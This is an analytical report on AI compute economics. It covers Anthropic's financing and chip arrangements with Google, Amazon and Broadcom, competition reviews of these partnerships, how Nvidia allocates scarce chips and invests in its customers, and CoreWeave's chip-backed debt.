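Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money that it can't draw whenever it wants. Google's further funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google may defer payment if Anthropic misses its targets. Rijo puts the funding that Google can tie to revenue at $30 billion. Zinner describes up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request until the end of 2030, on top of $10 billion of shares that Google had already bought. The two accounts may differ only in whether they count the first $10 billion. Zinner also says that Google's purchase of about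 $10 billion of shares in November would reduce the remaining funding by up to the same amount.

Anthropic says it has usually exceeded the targets, but the targets are secret. The condition would matter most in a downturn, when Anthropic would still owe Google its minimum payments while Google could hold back its investment. But Anthropic has more than $200 billion available, so it could currently do without Google's money.

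Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion is tied more directly to chips. Each $5 billion step becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. When $6.2 billion of older loans fall due, Amazon can also recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic for sales of Claude. Because Amazon already collects money from Anthropic's customers, it doesn't have to wait for Anthropic to pay, as an ordinary lender would.

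Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, finances them in at least three ways:

- It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. Anthropic can never draw this money as cash.
- Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom will cover losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.
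- Another company, which bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, as Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes.

The rent notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covers $1 billion of rent with a note, it owes about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.31 billion after three. The rate is 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract.

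These arrangements let Anthropic use TPUs that Google does not own. In the two leasing deals, a special-purpose company backed by lenders owns the chips, and Broadcom carries much of the risk. Broadcom has no frontier model to favour, and it would lose a lot of money if Anthropic failed. Anthropic still depends on Google and Broadcom to design the next chip.

### What a host could do to a rival

Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts of interest difficult to anticipate or mitigate. A prospectus has to list risks, so this warning is not a claim that a supplier has already behaved badly.

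When capacity is short, a cloud company has to choose between its own products, Anthropic and its other customers. Google, for instance, can use a TPU for its Gemini models or rent it to Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft sell their own models and own part of OpenAI. Anthropic warns that its cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested".

Under the contracts, a host doesn't get paid for capacity it fails to deliver, and Anthropic could leave after a serious breach. But these remedies only release Anthropic from paying, which is little help in a shortage because it still wouldn't have the chips. Dedicated buildings probably protect it better. Amazon, for example, could hardly give the chips at the Indiana campus it runs for Anthropic to another customer without Anthropic noticing.

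Claude seems to have been short of capacity. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, against 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, according to Patience. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47% in a single quarter, and its purchases of computing power may not have kept up. That explanation is simpler than the idea that Google kept the best supply for itself, and it fits the survey at least as well. Some of the limits are also ordinary features of cheaper subscriptions. There is no public evidence that any of the three hosts diverted capacity it had promised to Anthropic.

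As Anthropic's hosts, Amazon and Google also know how many chips it rents from them, when it wants more and roughly how hard the machines are working. The funding conditions give Google a reason to follow Anthropic's revenue and Amazon a reason to follow Anthropic's growth in computing capacity. Both companies see prices and commercial terms when they resell Claude. Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through cloud providers' marketplaces between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

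Technical separation protects the most valuable secrets better than it protects this business information. Amazon says that its Nitro system, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers, prevents its staff from logging in to a customer's machine. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine the claim. Nitro should therefore keep Amazon's staff away from Anthropic's training code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on servers Anthropic rents. But on Bedrock, Amazon's service for reselling models, Amazon runs copies of the models in accounts it controls, and keeps the developers out so that they can't read customers' prompts. Anthropic relies more on contract terms and Amazon's internal rules to protect its models there.

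No host is publicly known to have used what it learned about a rival to help its own models. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that this hasn't happened than it would be for diverted chips, because a product manager could use a rival's growth figures and leave little trace.

Pricing gives the hosts another advantage. In 2025, the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales made through them, according to Reuters' figures. Anthropic also spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, including training, in the third quarter of 2026. Google pays no marketplace fee when it sells Gemini on its own cloud, and it doesn't pay another cloud company's profit margin on its computing. It could raise Anthropic's costs by increasing the fee on Claude or the rent on TPUs, while putting pressure on Claude's prices by cutting the price of Gemini.

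Long contracts presumably fix many of the prices, but Anthropic has blacked out commercial details such as the price of each group of TPUs. Competition between the clouds also helps protect Anthropic, because a customer who finds Claude too expensive on Google Cloud can buy it elsewhere. Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in the third quarter. The company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than its long contracts. TechCrunch linked the extra cost to smaller providers, so it isn't evidence of a squeeze by Amazon or Google.

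The hosts can't vote their Anthropic shares, so the shares seem to give them less power than the size of their stakes suggests. But the shares do change the hosts' incentives. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its shares and notes in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Cutting Anthropic off would badly damage that investment. Amazon's shareholding protects Anthropic much less from high prices, because if Amazon charges an extra dollar, it receives the whole dollar and bears only about 15 cents of the loss through its 14.6% stake.

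Another, less obvious drawback of nonvoting shares is weaker disclosure. Companies listing in the United States must describe dealings with their major holders, but only voting shares count in deciding who is a major holder. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, Anthropic's largest commercial relationships therefore fall outside the related-party sections of its prospectus. Investors can still read about them elsewhere in the document, though not in the standard form used for dealings with insiders.

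### What the regulators found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, studied these relationships before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

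The staff found that the cloud companies received shares or rights to revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or a right to be consulted on certain decisions. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The partners also exchanged technical and financial information that other companies couldn't get. The staff identified three possible harms: other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled engineers, the labs might find it harder to change clouds, and the cloud companies might gain an unfair advantage from what they learned.

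The FTC did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. It had used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to decide whether a company has done wrong. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair a few days later, dissented from part of the report. The FTC has since brought no public case against the three partnerships. In October 2026 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, but for an investigation into AI safety (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Lina Khan, who had opened the study as chair, told Axios in November that the shareholdings created "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

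The British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), asked a narrower question, which was whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could investigate. It closed all three reviews because it decided that the answer was no, but for different reasons:

- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Anthropic's British turnover was not above £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of any relevant British market was too small. The CMA did not have to settle whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.
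- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** The CMA concluded that Google had not acquired "material influence", the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** The CMA thought that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not moved up to actual control, so there was no new merger to review.

None of these decisions established that the partnerships were harmless to competition. The reason for closing the Amazon case also appears outdated. Anthropic's worldwide revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its British turnover is almost certainly well above the threshold now. The CMA would still need a new transaction or a change in Amazon's influence to open another merger review.

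The US Department of Justice came closer to breaking one of these ties. After winning its case over Google's monopoly in internet search, it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm it and reduce competition. The department dropped the request in March 2025 and sought only advance notice of future AI investments. Google has since invested many billions of dollars more.

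### Several suppliers and three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It has described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner, but it has signed agreements of similar size with Amazon (up to 5 gigawatts) and with Google and Broadcom (5 gigawatts). Unlike OpenAI in 2023, which could only ask Microsoft for more chips, Anthropic can go to several suppliers, and each knows it may lose the next contract to another.

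Using three clouds gives Anthropic some protection against losing any one of them. Google accounts for 44% of its minimum payments to the three, Amazon for 40% and Microsoft for 16%. If one stopped supplying Anthropic tomorrow, the others could keep Claude running, although probably with much tighter limits for users. Anthropic couldn't quickly replace the lost capacity, because its remaining suppliers have few spare chips and its take-or-pay contracts already cover much of what it will receive from them.

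Moving work between types of chip is also harder than moving it between buildings. Each type needs its own low-level software, and engineers have to tune and test Claude on all three. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One, a setup error on TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and another involved the software that translates programs for TPUs. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to sort out the bugs, partly because the symptoms differed between platforms.

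The three chip designs Anthropic uses all depend on TSMC and the same few memory makers, so a fire or a blockade in Taiwan would disrupt all its chip suppliers at once.

Most of the alternatives are rivals too. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell competing models, and Anthropic's contracts with these four make up most of the $475 billion in cloud purchases that Kahn counted. Once fully delivered, the SpaceX capacity would cost about $37 billion a year. Sean spreads the minimum payments to the three clouds evenly over their contracts and gets roughly $34 billion a year. SpaceX, which can leave on 90 days' notice, may therefore be Anthropic's most expensive supplier.

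Most suppliers without frontier models are weaker companies. Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda after Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found. If those deals fail, Anthropic will have to rely even more on the companies it competes with.

Patience thinks that using several suppliers protects Anthropic but gives the hyperscalers considerable say over its costs. That seems right. No single host has the hold over Anthropic that Microsoft once had over OpenAI, and a host that tried to dictate terms would risk losing future business to another. But if each host separately decides to keep more chips for its own models, Anthropic will face shortages from all of its suppliers at once.

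## Nvidia: how scarce chips are allocated and why it buys stakes in customers

Most of the clouds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from buy chips from Nvidia. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data center sales were $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It could apparently have sold more. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling the next year, but that Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because its suppliers couldn't keep up. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion in the current year, so the gap is roughly

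$411 billion × (100% − 70%) ≈ $123 billion.

Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that memory was the worst bottleneck and that some buyers faced waits of up to a year. Demand exceeds supply by so much that Nvidia has to choose which customers wait.

### From forecast to delivery

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described how the company allocates chips to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Customers first tell Nvidia what they expect to need, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. They then have to place a purchase order, since a forecast alone doesn't secure any chips. Nvidia fills orders on a roughly first-come, first-served basis, but it may move another customer ahead if the first one's data center isn't ready or lacks some component.

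Suppose one cloud company orders chips in January for a building that will have power in October, and another orders in March for a building that will be ready in June. In a strict queue, the first company would get its chips first and store them until October. Nvidia can instead supply the second company first, so that the chips are used sooner. But this favours companies that already have sites and electricity, and Nvidia has published no standard for what counts as ready.

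Huang also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and sticks to the prices it quotes. That protects smaller buyers from a bidding war. It also makes Nvidia's discretion matter more, because a customer can't get around it by offering more money.

Nvidia's customers generally pay shortly after delivery rather than in advance, and some with strong credit ratings get between 90 days and a year to pay, according to its accounts for the quarter to 26 July 2026. Customers paid $15.6 billion in advance in the first half of the fiscal year, equal to about 9% of revenue. Nvidia doesn't disclose which customers paid early or whether doing so got them chips sooner.

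The process seems less mechanical than Huang made it sound. He has always closely watched how Nvidia divides chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, and a simple queue wouldn't need the chief executive's attention. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Huang to dinner and "begged" for GPUs (Fortune, 2024). Huang confirmed the dinner to Patel but denied that they had begged, saying they just had to place an order.

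Nvidia can also stop an order after accepting it. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia told companies that build servers around its chips, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping to the four Asian countries, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). Nvidia then halted all server shipments, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report. Even previously approved orders reportedly had to go through Nvidia's compliance review again, usually for eight weeks or more.

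This is the best public evidence of how far Nvidia's control extends, since other companies already had the servers. The cause was a change in the law, so it doesn't show that Nvidia withholds chips for commercial reasons. Nvidia is also setting up a team to assess the national security risks of its customers, according to *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026).

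### Allegations of favouritism

Huang told investors in February 2024, "We allocate fairly." Nvidia needs customers to believe this, according to Fortune (2024), because those who suspect favouritism may turn to AMD or order more chips than they need. A buyer who expects to receive half of its order has a reason to ask for double, which makes the shortage look worse than it is.

Rivals have accused Nvidia of using the queue to punish disloyalty. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip start-up Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that potential customers were afraid to be seen meeting his company in case Nvidia delayed their orders. Nvidia denies such conduct and says that it wins on merit. Nobody has published an order that Nvidia demonstrably delayed for this reason. Frightened customers would be unlikely to come forward, but Ross also had an interest in explaining why they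 weren't buying from him. (Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology.)

Competition authorities can demand the internal records that would settle the matter. Their public findings so far are thin:

| Authority | What it has looked at | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Whether Nvidia penalises buyers that also use rivals' chips, according to press reports from 2024 | No complaint or finding |
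| European Commission | Whether Nvidia ties products together; its purchase of the software company Run:ai | Approved the purchase in December 2024, but thought Nvidia probably dominant in data center GPUs; no finding of abuse |
| French competition authority | Graphics chips and cloud computing, including an unannounced inspection in September 2023 | A 2024 opinion raised concerns about dependence on Nvidia's software and its investments in clouds; no known decision against Nvidia |
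| China's market regulator | Whether Nvidia broke the conditions of its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox | Preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025 |

EU law prohibits abusing a dominant position but not holding one, so the Commission's view of Nvidia's market position doesn't establish wrongdoing. The Chinese finding is the only adverse one, and it has little to do with favouritism among AI labs. China had approved the Mellanox purchase on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls then forced Nvidia to sell them weaker chips. Nvidia could now face fines and restrictions in China for complying with those controls, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's annual report.

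A newer allegation is that Nvidia created the shortage itself. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that large cloud companies were starting to find Nvidia's hardware too expensive, just as an "avalanche" of chip wafers and memory was about to arrive. Huang responded by financing additional smaller cloud companies that would buy the chips. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays speculation that this amounted to artificial scarcity.

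I wouldn't expect a company trying to keep chips scarce to help small clouds buy more of them, since that puts more chips on the market.

 

Nvidia's accounts don't show a growing stockpile either. Its stock of finished goods fell from $8.8 billion in January to $6.9 billion in July, while its sales rose. Some chips may be sitting in customers' warehouses, as the critic Ed Zitron claims, but Nvidia would already have sold those.

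In late November, sellers were struggling with unsold servers and rental prices were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. This suggests that the shortage is uneven. The new export rules may have contributed by cutting off some buyers. If the surplus lasts, Nvidia's power to decide who gets chips first will matter less, because chips will be easy to find.

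### What ties buyers to Nvidia

The best-known tie is CUDA, the software platform for running calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia has developed it for about twenty years, and AI researchers have written an enormous amount of code on top of it. Huang makes a mostly practical case for CUDA, saying that developers can find Nvidia GPUs in every major cloud and that when a program fails, the fault is more likely to be in their own code than in the layers underneath.

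Nvidia also sells the networking between chips. Its NVLink joins the GPUs in a rack closely enough that they behave much like a single machine. A buyer who replaces the GPUs may therefore have to replace the network and rewrite software too. Nvidia also lends engineers to AI labs, and Huang says they often make a lab's code run twice as fast.

Nvidia's commitments to buy memory, manufacturing and other supplies rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that this buying denies rivals the production capacity they need. There is no documented evidence that Nvidia intends this, and a company expecting 70% growth would have to buy a lot of memory anyway. But the purchases may limit AMD's supply about as much whether or not Nvidia intends them to.

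The largest buyers are less tied to Nvidia than they used to be, because Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic can afford engineers to write their own low-level software. Patel told Huang that a rival chip doesn't have to beat Nvidia's if it is cheap enough. Huang replied that there was little to save, because Nvidia's gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) is about 70% and the companies that help design custom chips earn about 65%.

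That five-point difference in margin lowers the price by 14%. A chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100 at a 70% margin and about $86 at 65%. Nvidia's margin in the October quarter was almost 75%. At that margin, a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100, compared with about $71 at 65%, a saving of 29%. This assumes that both chips cost the same to make and do the same work, and Huang disputes the second part. He says that no platform offers better performance for its total cost, and complains that Google and Amazon won't submit their chips to public comparisons.

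In April 2026, Huang also called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", and attributed all the growth of TPUs and Trainium to it. This looked doubtful even then, because OpenAI had signed up for Trainium capacity two months earlier and most of Google's own compute was TPUs.

Hyperscalers still appear to want Nvidia's GPUs, but other customers now seem to drive more of its growth. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue in the October quarter. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller clouds, businesses and other buyers, and was almost three times as much as a year earlier.

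### Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Explaining why Nvidia invests in labs, Huang told Patel that the company hadn't been in a position to back Anthropic early on, as Google and Amazon did. He said he hadn't understood that venture capitalists would never provide enough money. He called this his mistake and said he wouldn't make it again.

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan that tied investment directly to chips. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as it did so, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, cites an estimate by NewStreet Research that each $10 billion would bring Nvidia $35 billion in GPU purchases or lease payments. Nvidia would thus have supplied

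$10 billion ÷ $35 billion ≈ 29%

of the money that OpenAI paid it. At a 75% margin, hardware that sells for $35 billion costs Nvidia about $9 billion to supply. Even if its OpenAI shares became worthless, Nvidia would come out about $16 billion ahead, provided that OpenAI found the other $25 billion elsewhere and wouldn't have bought the chips anyway.

The plan was only a letter of intent, and the companies didn't carry it out in that form. Instead, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, in the same $110 billion funding round as Amazon, for a stake of about 3.6% at the round's valuation. It bought shares at the same price as other investors rather than releasing money gigawatt by gigawatt. The investment was still linked to chip sales. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) reports that it came with multi-year computing commitments.

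Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, reportedly up to $10 billion, as part of a partnership under which Claude runs on Nvidia systems in Microsoft's cloud. It bought more shares when Anthropic went public.

These are part of a much larger portfolio. Nvidia's stakes in private companies were worth $47.9 billion in July 2026, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. It held roughly the same amount in shares of listed companies.

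### AMD's warrants and Cerebras's exclusivity clause

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, had less cash to offer, so it paid OpenAI in its own shares. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The deal could make OpenAI one of AMD's biggest shareholders.

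OpenAI can't use the warrants until they vest. The first batch vests when AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, and later batches vest as purchases rise to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last batch, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones. The warrants expire in October 2030.

Suppose for simplicity that the batches are equal. Each gigawatt then earns OpenAI

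160 million ÷ 6 ≈ 26.7 million shares.

A batch that vests when AMD's shares trade at $300 is worth about $8 billion, and OpenAI pays about $267,000 for it. If OpenAI stops after one gigawatt, it gets only the first batch. If it buys all six gigawatts but the share price never reaches $600, it loses the last batch. If all the batches vest and the shares trade at $600, they are worth $96 billion.

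The warrants work like a volume discount that AMD's shareholders pay for. AMD had about 1.6 billion shares at the time, so if OpenAI exercised all the warrants, it would own about 9% of the enlarged company. The warrants give OpenAI a reason to buy more AMD chips and to want AMD to do well, but nothing in the published terms stops it from buying Nvidia's chips.

The chip company Cerebras went further. It warns investors in its prospectus that its December 2025 contract with OpenAI, among other customer agreements, restricts it from selling "certain products and services" to "certain named competitors" of those customers. The restriction may not cover everything Cerebras makes, and the warning doesn't identify the competitors.

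OpenAI had the bargaining power to get this. Cerebras had revenue of $510 million in 2025, 86% of it from two connected customers in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI offered Cerebras a much larger market and lent it $1 billion at 6% interest. Amazon later negotiated its own exclusivity terms and warrants for up to 2.7 million Cerebras shares, which vest mainly as Amazon buys more from Cerebras.

The Cerebras contract lets a lab limit who else can buy the company's chips, though Cerebras is too small for this to cut the lab's rivals off from computing power. No lab is publicly known to have similar power over Nvidia. Nvidia has negotiated exclusivity for itself, for example by guaranteeing part of the rent at OpenAI's planned Ohio campus, which in return will host almost only Nvidia hardware.

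### The circular-financing dispute

Critics say Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales, much as Microsoft did when it invested in OpenAI, which spent the money on Azure. Investors may therefore overestimate independent demand. Kahn compares this with the dot-com boom, when makers of telecoms equipment lent customers money to buy it. Just before the crash, Cisco and Nortel had each provided customer financing worth more than 10% of annual revenue. Many of those customers then went bankrupt.

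Nvidia's private stakes look large by that standard. They equalled about 16% of its revenue over the twelve months to July 2026:

$47.9 billion ÷ $302.9 billion ≈ 16%.

The comparison is rough, because some of the stakes are in companies that buy few chips and the total includes gains in value. The stakes are also mostly shares rather than loans, and Nvidia is far more profitable than the telecoms companies were. It could write off all its private stakes and lose less than its operating profit for the July quarter, which was about $64 billion.

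Defenders argue the money builds something useful. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told DW that the relationships make strategic sense and that genuine demand supports the investment. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and the chips it rents are running. In the worst dot-com cases, by contrast, companies such as Global Crossing swapped payments of equal value just to inflate their revenue.

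The case that Nvidia's revenue is fragile is much stronger than the case that it is fake, which seems weak. Gains on shares contributed $23.7 billion to Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the first half of the fiscal year, about a sixth of the total. If AI companies lost value, those gains would reverse just as the same companies were cutting their chip orders. Nvidia's guarantees for customers' data centers, worth up to $108.5 billion, would add to the losses.

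Nvidia's management was reportedly divided over these deals. Kress pushed in August for fewer circular deals and a smaller commitment to OpenAI, according to *NVIDIA Allegedly Engineered Scarcity By Funding AI Startups To Buy Its GPUs* (2026), a second-hand summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. The falling rental prices in November suggest that her caution was reasonable for the smaller clouds, whose demand depends most on Nvidia's help.

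### Does a shareholding change who gets chips?

A deal can be financially sound and still give Nvidia's partners better access to scarce chips. When Nvidia announced the $100 billion plan, however, a spokesperson said in a statement reproduced by 3DTested that its investments would not affect supply to other customers. Huang told Patel that Nvidia tries not to pick winners, so when it invests in one AI developer, it invests in all of them.

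Nvidia has less reason to favour any one lab because it owns shares in several that compete. It also has a strong reason to keep the hyperscalers happy, since they buy more than half of its data center products. No public evidence shows that it moved OpenAI or Anthropic ahead of another customer because it owned their shares. But outsiders couldn't easily detect this. They would need to know when competing customers ordered their chips, were ready for them and received them, and Nvidia doesn't publish those dates.

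Nvidia can also influence who gets chips by choosing whom to finance, even if it treats every order fairly. Its money lets a company order chips it couldn't otherwise afford, which in a shortage leaves fewer for other customers. Huang said that CoreWeave wouldn't exist without Nvidia's support.

### Proposals to put American buyers first

Huang also told Patel that American labs are the first to hear about Nvidia's new technology and have the "first chance to buy it". This is hard to reconcile with filling orders only by the date they were placed. Some members of Congress have tried to make a similar priority compulsory.

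The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would require chipmakers to put American buyers ahead of those in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Before exporting advanced AI chips to one of those countries, a company would have to certify that American customers had been able to buy them first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it wasn't offering the foreign buyer better terms. Nvidia would still decide which American companies to supply first.

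Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the bill, which would have given them priority over Chinese competitors for the same chips. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist. That claim is hard to accept in full during a shortage, because chips that need the same memory draw on the same limited supply wherever they are sold. But Nvidia could reasonably answer that an older chip made for China doesn't always use capacity that its newest products need.

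The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December after opposition from Nvidia and the White House. It will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it first.

The Commerce Department adopted part of the idea anyway. In January 2026 it said it would consider licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but exporters would have to certify that the sales wouldn't delay American orders, and shipments to China couldn't exceed half the volume sold to American customers. These conditions have little effect on allocation for now, because Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center chips in China in its latest forecast.

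## CoreWeave: the neocloud between chipmaker and lab

CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud. It borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips and rents them to customers such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. It doesn't design chips or develop frontier models, so it depends on Nvidia for supply, on a few customers for income and on lenders to fund much of its growth. In October 2026 many investors lost confidence in its debt.

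### From cryptocurrency mining to AI

Three commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. They bought GPUs to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded people for doing certain calculations. When cryptocurrency prices fell, they started renting GPUs to other businesses. Ethereum stopped rewarding miners in September 2022, and ChatGPT came out two months later. When AI companies began to need large numbers of GPUs, CoreWeave already knew how to buy and run them.

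Nvidia helped CoreWeave grow by buying shares in it, supplying hundreds of thousands of GPUs and agreeing to rent some of them back for $1.3 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*. In early 2023 the investment firm Blackstone was still debating whether to put billions of dollars into such a little-known company, according to Campbell in *How CoreWeave's Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning*. That August, Blackstone and Magnetar Capital led a $2.3 billion loan to the company, with CoreWeave's chips as security.

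Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. OpenAI signed its own contract in March 2025, two months after Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity. Meta followed that September and has committed $14.2 billion through 2031 (Faisal, 2026, *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*). CoreWeave still relies on very few customers, and the top three brought in 72% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI 'neocloud' provider will claw its way out*).

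Other neoclouds have similar origins. IREN, an Australian company, mined Bitcoin, and Britain's Nscale grew out of a mining business. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, emerged from the breakup of the Russian internet company Yandex. Lambda, in California, used to sell computers to AI researchers. Microsoft has rented capacity from all four, even though it competes with them. Firmus, another Australian company, depends more visibly on Nvidia, which has joined its last three funding rounds. In June 2026 Nvidia also agreed to support Firmus's purchase of server racks holding at least 170,000 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $15 billion, according to Parekh.

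### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave has a junk credit rating, which makes it expensive to borrow on its own name. It therefore also borrows against individual customer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, went through seven of these loans clause by clause. All are delayed draw term loans, which means that the lenders agree on a total in advance and pay it out as CoreWeave buys equipment. In outline, a loan works like this:

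1. CoreWeave signs a contract with a customer and sets up a subsidiary to hold the deal.
2. The subsidiary borrows money, with the chips and the customer's contract as security, and uses it to buy GPUs from the parent company.
3. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's account. Lenders collect their interest and principal from that account before the parent can take any profit.
4. The parent gets whatever is left. It also has to find the money for everything the loan doesn't cover, including the rest of the equipment, company overheads and interest on its own bonds.

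The loans finance 60% to 90% of the equipment. Their interest rates range from 2.25 to 13 percentage points above a benchmark rate, depending largely on the customer. The cheapest is an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, reportedly backed by contracts with Meta.

The structure protects the lenders from the parent's other debts, but it doesn't protect the parent from a bad deal, because the parent guarantees most of these loans. The parent also carries most of the recent borrowing. CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Only about $8.0 billion of that was in the subsidiaries, and the other $17.9 billion was the parent's own borrowing or credit from equipment suppliers. Adding the third quarter's increase to the $35.6 billion CoreWeave owed in June gives about $48 billion, excluding building leases.

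### When the contract ends before the loan

In August 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). CoreWeave will have to rent the chips out again before it has repaid the lenders.

Suppose a subsidiary buys $1 billion of equipment with a $700 million loan and $300 million from the parent. A customer agrees to pay $400 million a year for three years, and running the equipment costs $100 million a year. The subsidiary repays $140 million of the loan every year, plus 10% interest on what it still owes. After three years the contract ends, and the chips rent for half as much because newer ones are faster.

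| Year | Rent ($m) | Running costs ($m) | Loan payment ($m) | Left for the parent ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 210 | 90 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 196 | 104 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 182 | 118 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 168 | −68 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 154 | −54 |

By the end of year three, the parent has received $312 million, slightly more than it put in, but the subsidiary still owes $280 million. Over the next two years, the rent falls $122 million short of what the subsidiary needs. If the parent has guaranteed the loan, it has to cover that shortfall and loses $110 million on the deal overall. It would have made $290 million if rents had stayed at $400 million.

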